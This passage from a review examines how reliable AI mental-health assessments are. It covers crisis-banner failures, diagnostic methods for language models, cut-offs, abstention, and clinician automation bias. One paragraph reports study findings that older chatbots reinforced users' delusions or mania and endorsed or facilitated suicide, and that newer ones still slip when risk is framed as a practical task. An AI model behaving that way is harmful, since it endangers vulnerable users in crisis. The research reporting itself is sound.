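Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to the American 988 crisis line. They tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants, and ten of the vignettes never triggered the banner in any variant. For one patient who had thought about a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette described only symptoms, but in none when it added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

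In both versions, ChatGPT Health's advice to this patient was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians on the team considered that level of urgency acceptable, so only the banner failed. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the banner was less reliable when the risk was greater. The evidence for that is weak, because the banner appeared for one of the six vignettes that mentioned a method and three of the other eight. But the laboratory example is convincing evidence that irrelevant information can switch the banner off.

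Xiao and colleagues found that, in their questions about older adults, models were better at recognising warning signs than at responding to them. GPT-5.5 Instant recognised all the warning signs in 80% of the relevant questions, but gave a complete crisis response in only 40% of emergencies. The figures were 70% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 57% and 13% for Seed2.0 Pro. The recognition figures come from 60 questions and the response figures from 30, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

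Alerts to other people can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on one such failure.

Models have quickly improved at handling obvious crises. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released since May 2024. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They still struggled when a user presented the danger as a practical task, such as getting help with a farewell note. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar test by the company Mpathic, in which six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers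 about suicide but had trouble when risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

### Is an imperfect assessment better than none?

Defenders of AI assessment point out that most people who need a clinician can't get one. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that the median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and that in low-income countries fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety receive any care. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 13% of Americans under 18 and 22% of adults have already used chatbots for mental health advice. For them, a structured assessment with a known error rate might replace an improvised one rather than no assessment at all.

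The argument depends on a score leading to care, and the randomised evidence so far is discouraging. In DISCOVER, people who heard their result were no less depressed six months later than those who didn't, and they were not significantly more likely to use health services. An earlier randomised trial of online feedback by Batterham and colleagues, cited by Sikorski and colleagues, also found no sign that feedback reduced depression or led more people into treatment. Cost probably doesn't explain this in Germany, where health insurance covers treatment for depression. Both trials used questionnaires, and a chatbot might be more persuasive because it can answer objections or help someone book an appointment. But that benefit would come from the help that follows the score, so a trial would have to test it separately.

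A rough equation shows what the argument depends on:

net benefit = (cases found × extra share who get effective care × benefit of that care) − (false flags × average harm) − (missed cases × average harm of reassurance).

If a score doesn't lead anyone into care, the first term is zero, so even a perfectly accurate assessment achieves nothing by this measure. Getting more people from a score into treatment may therefore matter more than raising sensitivity by a few points. The equation leaves out other benefits, such as the self-understanding that some of Sikorski's interviewees described.

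Scarcity makes the calculation harder because treating one person can mean turning another away. Suppose 1,000 people take an assessment with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and 100 of them have depression. It flags 85 people with depression and 135 without. A clinic has 50 free appointments:

| How the clinic fills 50 appointments | Patients with depression |
|---|---|
| Random choice from all 1,000 people | 5 |
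| Random choice from the 220 flagged people | about 19 |
| Waiting list on which half the people have depression | 25 |

The assessment is almost four times as good as choosing at random, but worse than this waiting list. A real list might contain a smaller share of people with depression, or leave out those too ill or ashamed to come forward, and then the assessment could be the better choice. Whether it is depends on who would otherwise get the appointments, which a study of accuracy alone doesn't measure.

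A chatbot can be a helpful companion or therapist and still give a misleading score. SmarterArticles describes a meta-analysis of 38 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by a small amount (0.31 standard deviations), but this doesn't show that their scores are accurate.

A more useful trial would compare an AI assessment, the same assessment with a booked appointment, and the care people would otherwise receive. It would follow people with low scores as well as high ones, and count unneeded treatment and longer waits for other patients alongside any improvement. Detecting a rise in worsening suicidal thoughts from 6% to 12% takes about 350 people per group, slightly more than DISCOVER's average of 316. Rarer harms would require a much larger trial, with about 4,700 people per group to detect a rise in suicide attempts from 0.5% to 1%. A health service that can't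 introduce such a tool everywhere at once could introduce it to clinics in random order, and compare clinics that have it with those still waiting.

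## What makes a wrong score less likely?

Most ways of preventing wrong scores reduce one kind of error but increase another. A system that requires stronger evidence before naming a disorder will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also miss some people who are ill, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error.

### Decision trees

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, found that models give far too many diagnoses when simply asked for a diagnosis. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, San Francisco, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o vignettes from a psychiatric casebook. They used some of the 93 vignettes to refine their prompts and the rest to test the models, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*. GPT-4o,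 the best model, named 76.7% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

The researchers then took decision trees from American Psychiatric Association Publishing's *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, which has 30 of them, each starting from a symptom. They turned the trees into yes-or-no questions. The model answered one question at a time, and its answers determined the path to a diagnosis.

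The handbook's method, which PsychiatryOnline outlines, is to rule out feigned symptoms, then drugs and other substances, then physical illness, before choosing among the mental disorders. Suppose a woman has felt low, slept badly and lacked energy since she started a new medicine. A model asked directly for a diagnosis might list major depression, insomnia disorder and adjustment disorder. In a simplified version of the decision tree for depressed mood, an early question is whether a substance or medicine explains the low mood. If it does, the model moves towards medication-induced depression or just a side effect, and never reaches major depression. If not, it moves to a question about physical causes, such as an underactive thyroid. The model reaches the questions that separate major depression from bipolar disorder and other conditions only after ruling out those causes too.

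With the trees, 65.3% of GPT-4o's diagnoses were correct, and it made 70.9% of the diagnoses it should have. The table gives these percentages as approximate counts.

| Per 100 correct diagnoses in the casebook | Asked directly | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 77 | 71 |
| Missed | 23 | 29 |
| Wrong diagnoses added | about 113 | about 38 |

The trees removed about 75 wrong diagnoses but led to six more missed ones. Missed cases are predictable, because one mistaken "yes" near the top of a tree keeps the model from reaching the right branch. The drop in sensitivity was not statistically significant for GPT-4o in this comparison, but it was in four of the study's six experiments. The trees significantly improved positive predictive value in all six.

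Adapting the trees also takes work. Dolan reports that the researchers had to reword the questions because the models confused substance use with medication side effects and misread technical terms. Sarma told Dolan that he would expect much worse performance in practice.

In a live conversation, the system must also get the answer to each question. In *WiseMind*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a system that follows trees from the same handbook. After each reply, it decides whether the person meets the current criterion, doesn't meet it, needs another question or has contradicted an earlier answer. With simulated patients, a single model was right 31.6% of the time with a plain prompt, at most 37.7% with the criteria as unstructured text, and 70.7% with the tree. The complete system reached 85.6%.

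That test favours the tree, because Wu and colleagues generated the patients' stories from the tree's paths. In the study's 180 sessions with "real users", six people with computing backgrounds retold those stories. The supplementary material also gives a much stronger single-model baseline for depression (79.2%, against 83.3% for WiseMind), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Other ways of adding structure may not help. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) introduces a tool that extracts symptoms from a case and matches them to a database of official criteria. On 35 exam questions, plain ChatGPT-4o was significantly more likely than CapyEngine to include the right diagnosis among its top five or ten. CapyEngine ran on the older GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the gap. It also doesn't work through a sequence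 of exclusions, which is how a decision tree removes false positives.

### Self-checking

A simpler method is to have the model review its own list of diagnoses. The same San Francisco group tested this on 106 vignettes in a second study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026). The model first lists every diagnosis that seems to apply. Software then picks two and prompts the model separately to decide whether the patient needs both diagnoses or whether one explains the case better.

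Suppose the list is major depression, adjustment disorder and insomnia disorder. If the model keeps only major depression from the first pair, the software deletes adjustment disorder and moves on to major depression and insomnia disorder. It stops when it has compared all the remaining pairs or only one diagnosis is left.

The study also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The casebook listed 163 diagnoses in all.

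| Model | Self-check | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning off) | No | 124 | 133 | 39 |
| | Yes | 121 | 79 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 125 | 108 | 38 |
| | Yes | 120 | 72 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | No | 127 | 86 | 36 |
| | Yes | 121 | 67 | 42 |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | No | 135 | 48 | 28 |
| | Yes | 126 | 40 | 37 |

Reasoning models and the self-check each significantly raised positive predictive value without significantly changing sensitivity. With the self-check, o3-pro, a reasoning model, had an average positive predictive value of 77.9% and a sensitivity of 78.2%. The reasoning models made fewer errors of both kinds, but they may differ from the ordinary models in ways other than reasoning.

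The self-check can only remove diagnoses, not add them, and every model lost some correct ones, although the study found no significant loss. The check was worthwhile for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it removed 54 wrong diagnoses and three correct ones. For o3-pro, it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis did more harm than a missed one. These counts are small, and the study found no significant difference in the check's effect between model types.

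The self-check also can't rule out every disorder, because it always leaves at least one diagnosis. One vignette described someone with no disorder, and every model gave that person a diagnosis. A screening system would need a separate check for whether the person has any disorder, which the handbook's method includes as its final step.

### Evidence for each symptom

A system can rate each symptom separately, rather than judging a whole conversation at once, and quote the words that support each rating. It should then check whom the words describe, when the symptom occurred, whether the words cover the whole symptom and whether the speaker later took them back. In an example from *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a remark about a mother's insomnia doesn't count, and neither does insomnia in college. A complaint about sleep this week counts unless the speaker later corrects the time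 to last month.

These checks target errors such as counting old symptoms as current ones, but asking for a quotation had little effect in one study. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-plus judge whether a symptom was present in 87 cases. With a direct prompt, each model matched the clinical or questionnaire score in 52 cases, but the dialogue didn't sufficiently support about four in five of those correct answers. Correct but unsupported answers made up 48% to 49% of all cases with the direct prompt and 47% to 54% when the models had to quote the patient.

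The standard of evidence was so strict that no dialogue counted as sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no" was classed as unsupported. But even among symptoms that people's scores indicated they had, 76% lacked sufficient evidence in the dialogue. AI models made most of these judgements. Human annotators checked 120 of them and agreed with 76.5%, and using the human judgements barely changed the main result.

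The interview seems to matter more than the prompt. Xu and colleagues found sufficient evidence for 74% of the symptom ratings in Chinese psychiatric interviews, compared with 2% in American interviews about distress, although the two sets also differ in language and rating scale.

Adding up separate symptom ratings can raise a model's total score. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 AI raters. Each scored the same 189 interviews, with the PHQ-8 as the reference. When the models answered in digits, 8 of the 11 gave higher totals when their symptom ratings were added up than when they rated the total directly, although both methods ranked people about equally well. A developer who switches to symptom-by-symptom scoring may therefore need a new cut-off.

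A quotation makes a rating easier to check, but a well-structured rationale doesn't prove that the score is right. In the Korean cancer study, the model with the best-structured reasons was not the most accurate. Consistent symptom ratings don't prove it either. Lin's raters had a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, but a rater's alpha was unrelated to how well it identified people with high PHQ-8 scores.

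### Repeated runs

A model can give different answers to the same transcript, so developers sometimes run it several times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three runs make the same errors, accuracy stays at 80% and the extra runs only add cost.

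In practice, errors overlap heavily. Xu and colleagues found that five AI judging procedures agreed 87% of the time but provided about as much information as only 1.4 independent judges. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1's majority answer over three runs was right 72% of the time, compared with 73% when the randomness in its answers was set to zero, so voting had no visible benefit.

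Repeated runs are more useful as a warning. In Lin's study, raters that answered more consistently across runs tended to be more accurate, so unstable answers are a reason for distrust. Developers should also vary the prompt, because identical runs can repeat the same mistake. When Lin reversed the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. But picking the version of each model that was most stable across rewordings worked no better than using a sensible default.

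### Choosing a cut-off

Two of Lin's models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people almost equally well, but their scores were spread very differently across the scale. Among 100 people, 30 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would miss only one of the 30 but would flag 80 people, 51 of them wrongly. Developers can correct much of this difference by choosing a separate cut-off for each model.

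The best cut-off also depends on the population and on how much harm each kind of error does. At a cut-off of 3, Jin and colleagues' chatbot correctly flagged 25 of 28 people with depression and wrongly flagged 10 of 87 others. At a cut-off of 4, it correctly flagged 22 and wrongly flagged two. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 people in a clinic where 24% have depression, and to 1,000 members of the public, 5% of whom do.

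| | Clinic, cut-off 3 | Clinic, cut-off 4 | Public, cut-off 3 | Public, cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 26 | 51 | 5 | 11 |
| False alarms | 87 | 17 | 109 | 22 |

Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 avoids about three false alarms for each extra missed case in the clinic, but about 16 among the public. The lower cut-off is better when

harm of a missed case / harm of a false alarm > extra false alarms / extra cases found.

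If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the clinic should use 3 and the public service should use 4. A real service would need a larger sample before choosing.

Some groups are very different from both of these. Tieleman and colleagues report that 81.8% of the PHQ-9 scores from users of the mental health chatbot Ash were 10 or more. A system that flagged every user without reading any text would match the questionnaire result about 82% of the time.

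A service can adjust its cut-off with a small local sample. Lin used 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores and set each rater's cut-off so that it flagged about the right share of them. On the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Flagging nobody would have been correct about 70% of the time, so the improvement in accuracy is smaller than it sounds.

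Other adjustments had different trade-offs. One based on linear regression reduced disagreement to 16% but found only 42% of the people with high PHQ-8 scores. Another set the cut-off to catch at least 80% of the known cases. It found 78% of the cases among the remaining participants, but two raters still disagreed about 27% of people.

### Declining to give a score

A system can also abstain when it has too little evidence. Psychiatrists who reviewed a model's errors for *DepressLLM* (2025) commented in one case that the model should have noted the lack of information. In the simplest design, the model decides whether the conversation contains enough evidence before it reports a rating. When Xu and colleagues tried this, correct but unsupported answers fell to 21% to 40% of all cases, depending on the model. But the models answered only 35% to 68% of the cases, and most of their remaining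 correct answers lacked sufficient evidence.

A system can also withhold a decision when its raters disagree. Lin pooled the adjusted raters and kept a decision only if at least 80% of them agreed. This left 71% of people with a decision, and accuracy rose from 78% to 86%. Most of the gain came from leaving out people who were hard to classify, and they were more likely than the rest to have depression. The rule gave no decision for 21 of the 45 people with high PHQ-8 scores, compared with 22 of the 104 others.

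What happens to those people determines whether abstention helps. The pooled raters found about 26 of the 45 without abstention, but when abstention was allowed they found about 13 of the 24 who still received a decision. If everyone without a decision had an accurate clinical assessment, the total would rise to about 34. If the service treated "no score" as "no problem", the total would stay at 13, half as many as without abstention. A service that can't offer 43 extra assessments for every 149 people shouldn't copy this rule unchanged.

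### Testing before use and after updates

A service should test the complete system on people like its future users before relying on the scores. Forty people may be enough to set a rough cut-off, but not to measure accuracy. To estimate a sensitivity of around 85% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 50 people with the condition. That means recruiting about 200 people if 24% of them have it, or 1,000 if 5% do. They also need to test the cut-off on different people from those they used to choose it.

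The reference standard must be independent of the text that the model reads. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) examines a subtle way this can fail. Participants had one interview with ten questions based on the diagnostic criteria for depression, and a broader one about their lives, relationships and health. If a model scores someone's answers to the diagnostic questions and researchers check that score against a rating of the same answers, the two will agree partly because they share a source. The study therefore also compared the models' scores with the PHQ-9, which participants filled in separately. A service would get a stronger check by having a clinician interview each person without seeing the AI conversation or score.

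Testers should report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, including groups that demographic categories don't capture. Lin's raters flagged talkative people more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. Among people below the PHQ-8 cut-off, they also more often flagged those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Women's average PHQ-8 score was slightly higher than men's, but 16% of the raters reversed the difference.

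A successful test result may no longer hold after a system is updated. In Lin's study, moving from Llama 3.2 3B to the larger Llama 3.1 8B changed 73% of decisions about who to flag. Even running the same Qwen model in a compressed format with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones usually changed only 5%, but changed up to 37% for some raters.

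A service can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of interviews with known reference results and rescoring them after any change to the model, prompt, software or transcription. It should compare overall accuracy and count how many people's results change, because new errors can replace old ones without altering the total. An old correction may also stop working when the interviews change. Lin applied corrections from the first set of interviews to 86 new ones. Subtracting each rater's earlier average overestimate reduced the share flagged from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had high PHQ-8 scores. Cut-offs that had matched the share flagged in the first set worked better, flagging 37%, but still missed more than a quarter of the people with high scores.

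## Does human review catch the errors that remain?

Even a carefully tested system will give some wrong scores, and the obvious safeguard is to have a clinician check them. The clinician can confirm every score, review only the people the AI flags, audit a random sample, or rate each person before seeing the AI's result.

In the earlier example, an AI assessment of 1,000 people finds 85 of the 100 with depression and wrongly flags 135 others. Suppose a clinician who judges independently recognises 90% of people with depression and clears 90% of those without it.

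| Form of review | People the clinician assesses | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 135 |
| Flagged people only | 220 | about 24 | about 14 |
| Flagged people and 100 random others | 320 | about 22 | about 23 |
| Everyone, but the clinician accepts the AI's score without thought half the time | 1,000 | about 13 | about 113 |
| Everyone, with the clinician rating first and a colleague correctly settling all 220 disagreements | 1,000 | about 2 | about 14 |

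Reviewing only flagged people removes most false alarms, but it cannot find the 15 cases the AI missed, because nobody looks at them. The clinician also wrongly clears eight or nine people the AI had flagged correctly, which adds to the missed cases. An audit of 100 unflagged people would include about two of the 15, with a one-in-eight chance of including none. Such an audit is mainly useful for estimating how many cases the AI misses.

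If a clinician confirms every score, everyone's score gets reviewed. But a clinician who accepts half the scores without thought does worse than one working without the AI, who would miss ten cases and raise 90 false alarms. Having the clinician rate first works best, but it takes so much clinical time that little of the AI's advantage remains. The figures in the last row are also optimistic because they depend on the clinician and the AI making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same transcript.

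### Doctors and a meaningless label

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

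*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would correct a wrong AI classification when they could see the results of their own decisions. In the first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

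The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Effective drug | Worthless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
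| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Despite the evidence, most of the doctors did not override the AI. In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Six or seven of those 13 would have recovered with the drug but did not.

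The doctors' choices helped hide the mistake. With the ineffective drug, a typical doctor saw about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and about eight in the other. The recovery rates were the same, but a doctor who remembered recoveries instead of calculating rates would think the label was right. The typical doctor also left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison.

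These experiments don't show that a label from an AI is especially persuasive, because no group of doctors received the same labels from a human. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, without describing the labels as an AI's work. Unlike a clinician who has just interviewed someone, the doctors had no symptoms or history to weigh against the label. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated, either.

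### Wrong advice in mental health care

Psychiatrists also make worse decisions after wrong advice, even when they have a case description. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Five experts had scored each drug as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) for each patient. The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Compared with no advice, only the drop after bad advice was significant.

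A third of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, so a clinician who followed every one would have averaged 0.667 accuracy. The clinicians lost accuracy when the advice was bad and gained little when it was good. Their confidence hardly changed, from 3.67 out of 5 without advice to 3.62 with bad advice, so it was not a useful sign of the extra errors.

Explanations did not protect them. Their average score after bad advice depended on what came with it:

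| Explanation given with bad advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| An empty statement that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.311 |
| Prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for people with insomnia | 0.327 |
| Four details of the patient's history that supposedly led to the advice | 0.262 |

Only the last score was significantly lower than the score without advice, and the differences between the explanations could be due to chance. Still, the order of the scores fits research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). That research found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A clinician can check a prescribing rule against the case, but a list of true facts about the patient can make a bad recommendation look carefully tailored.

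Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the drug the AI recommended 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. But the more familiar clinicians made slightly worse choices overall, even though they followed the AI less often.

Psychiatrists can also be sceptical of AI advice that is correct. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 psychiatrists and trainees the same treatment recommendations, labelled as coming from either an AI or another psychiatrist. The AI label lowered their ratings only when the recommendation was correct. The study measured opinions rather than decisions, but it suggests that general distrust of AI is a poor way to find its errors.

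There is less evidence on diagnosis. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, had 21 clinicians review children's records for autism. In half the cases, software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time when the suggestion was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong. The published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. All ten concerned the same two children, whose records may simply have been difficult to judge.

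Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional access to GPT-4o's suggestions. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone.

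Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, at least in radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. None of these experiments concerned suicide risk, where wrongly accepting a low score could do the most harm.

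### Settling disagreements by simulation

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the German study that compared GPT-5.1 with 108 clinicians on three simulated interviews, reports a more hopeful result. After collecting the ratings, the researchers formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same interview. The two clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. The researchers compared three ways of settling each disagreement: choosing one of the two ratings at random, using a board-certified clinician's rating, or using GPT-5.1's. The table gives the share of disagreements each method settled correctly.

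| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

Choosing at random between two clinicians who disagree is easy to beat, because at most one of them can be right and the choice can't succeed more than half the time. Judging from the figures, one of the two was right in 82% to 92% of disagreements, so someone who always picked the better rating would have beaten GPT-5.1 comfortably. The comparison with board-certified clinicians is also weak, because only three to nine of them rated each interview. When both clinicians made the same mistake, it went unchecked, because only disagreements triggered a check.

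Above all, none of the clinicians saw GPT-5.1's answer. Software replaced the disputed ratings with the model's, as if the clinicians would always accept them. Real clinicians might reject the model's answer when it was right, accept it when it was wrong, or rate less carefully because they knew a model would settle disputes. If they saw the answer before rating, they might also disagree less often, and the model's mistakes would then go unchecked. The researchers say the simulation can't inform clinical use.

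Simulating the clinicians as well doesn't solve the problem. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) expands 276 interviews into 480,000 simulated reviews by artificial psychologists and reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23%. But the program starts with a 70%, 50% or 20% chance of acceptance, depending on the risk score, and turns some overrides into acceptances when overriding takes extra effort. The increase may come from these rules. Even a real increase would be harmful if the suggestions were wrong.

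Simulations of abstention usually assume that when an AI withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians who treated written cases of acute breathing failure, and showed that it can fail. The figures cover the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong.

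| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong prediction. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction to mean neither yes nor no. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a no, or that the predictions shown drew their attention away from the other conditions. A mental health service that passes "no score" cases to clinicians could face the same problem, although nobody has tested this with depression or suicide risk.

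### When patients side with the AI

Clinicians who correctly override an AI may still have to persuade the patient. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) asked 500 American adults to imagine having trouble with sleep, eating and concentration. In the scenario, a doctor finds no mental health problem, but a computer program indicates one. The program is right about 80% of the time and can't explain its conclusions. Of the respondents, 53% said this would make them question the doctor's assessment, 17% said it would not affect their trust, and most of the rest didn't know.

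The respondents were a sample of the general public, though 43% said they had been told at some point that they had a mental illness. They answered in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and their views may have changed since. Questioning a doctor is also different from rejecting the doctor's conclusion, and some doubt is reasonable. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time and the program 80%, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, the doctor is right with probability

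(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

The patient should be less sure than before, but should still think the doctor is more likely to be right.

Clinicians also have reason to avoid such a dispute. In the same survey, 82% of people said the professional would be responsible for an error made while working with a program, and only 6% named the company behind the program. A clinician may find it safer to refer the patient for more tests than to contradict an alarming score, but Benda and colleagues did not study how clinicians react.

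Sometimes the clinician doesn't know that an AI has given the patient a conflicting result. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,200 American psychologists in which 30% reported that patients had used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking help. In another survey it cites, 63% of people aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. A clinician who asks about chatbot use at the first appointment can deal with any disagreement openly.

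### When review adds protection

Review reduces the number of errors only if clinicians correct more wrong scores than they spoil right ones:

errors removed = (wrong scores × share corrected) − (right scores × share wrongly overturned).

If an AI gets 85 of 100 scores right and a reviewer overturns 10% of the right ones, the reviewer adds 8.5 errors. To make up for them, the reviewer must correct about 57% of the 15 wrong scores. In the autism study, the percentages imply that trained clinicians corrected four wrong suggestions but rejected seven right ones.

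Clinicians are more likely to achieve a net gain if they commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't prevent every error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave up a correct first judgement after seeing wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. A service should therefore record the first rating and send disagreements to a second clinician, instead of letting the first clinician quietly revise the rating.

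The reviewer also needs information that the AI didn't have. A clinician who only reads the transcript can correct the scoring, but one who talks to the person can also ask about past mania, physical illness or suicidal thoughts. A service that can't interview everyone should include a random sample of unflagged people among those it interviews, so that it can estimate how many cases it misses.

Reviewers won't necessarily notice from experience that a system is faulty. The doctors who treated 60 patients saw every outcome and still believed the labels. Someone has to compare error rates across the whole service. The service can also test its reviewers on past cases that have reference results, with deliberately wrong scores on some of them. It can then count how many wrong scores the reviewers correct and how many right ones they overturn.

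## What should people be told about the assessment and its result?

The person being assessed can catch mistakes that a reviewer would miss, because they know whether the insomnia they described was their own and whether last week was unusual. To catch these mistakes, they need to know what the AI was trying to measure and which of their remarks it relied on.

### Before the conversation

Before an assessment starts, the service should tell people that an AI system will ask the questions or score the answers, and explain why they are being assessed. Someone may accept a check for depression that could lead to treatment but refuse the same check from an employer.

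The service should also list every trait it will score. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes how people reacted to personal inferences a language model drew from their past chats. One woman was distressed by an inference about her perseverance under strain, which the model based on her remarks about caregiving and coursework. She had not expected the system to be able to work this out, though she did not dispute its accuracy. Participants also wanted to know what else the system could infer, how long it would keep the results and who would use them.

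People should be told who will see the transcript and the score, and how they will receive the result. Shen, Baum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry* that a phone alert suggesting mental health care could expose someone to stigma if classmates or colleagues see it. Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental state from data such as phone use, messages and sleep. *Digitalising mental health care*, a set of recommendations from the European Psychiatric Association, distinguishes data that people enter themselves from data that devices collect in the background. A service that analyses typing speed as well as answers should tell people, because they wouldn't guess it from the conversation.

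Telling people that an AI is assessing them may make them disclose less. In experiments by Raimi and colleagues, people were less willing to disclose information to a screening chatbot than to a human professional. Hiding the AI would be dishonest, so developers should test the assessment's accuracy on people who have been told about it.

The notice should also say whether a human will read a message that mentions suicide, how soon, and whether that person might contact relatives or the police. If nobody is monitoring the conversation, the service must say so, or a person in danger may wait for help that isn't coming.

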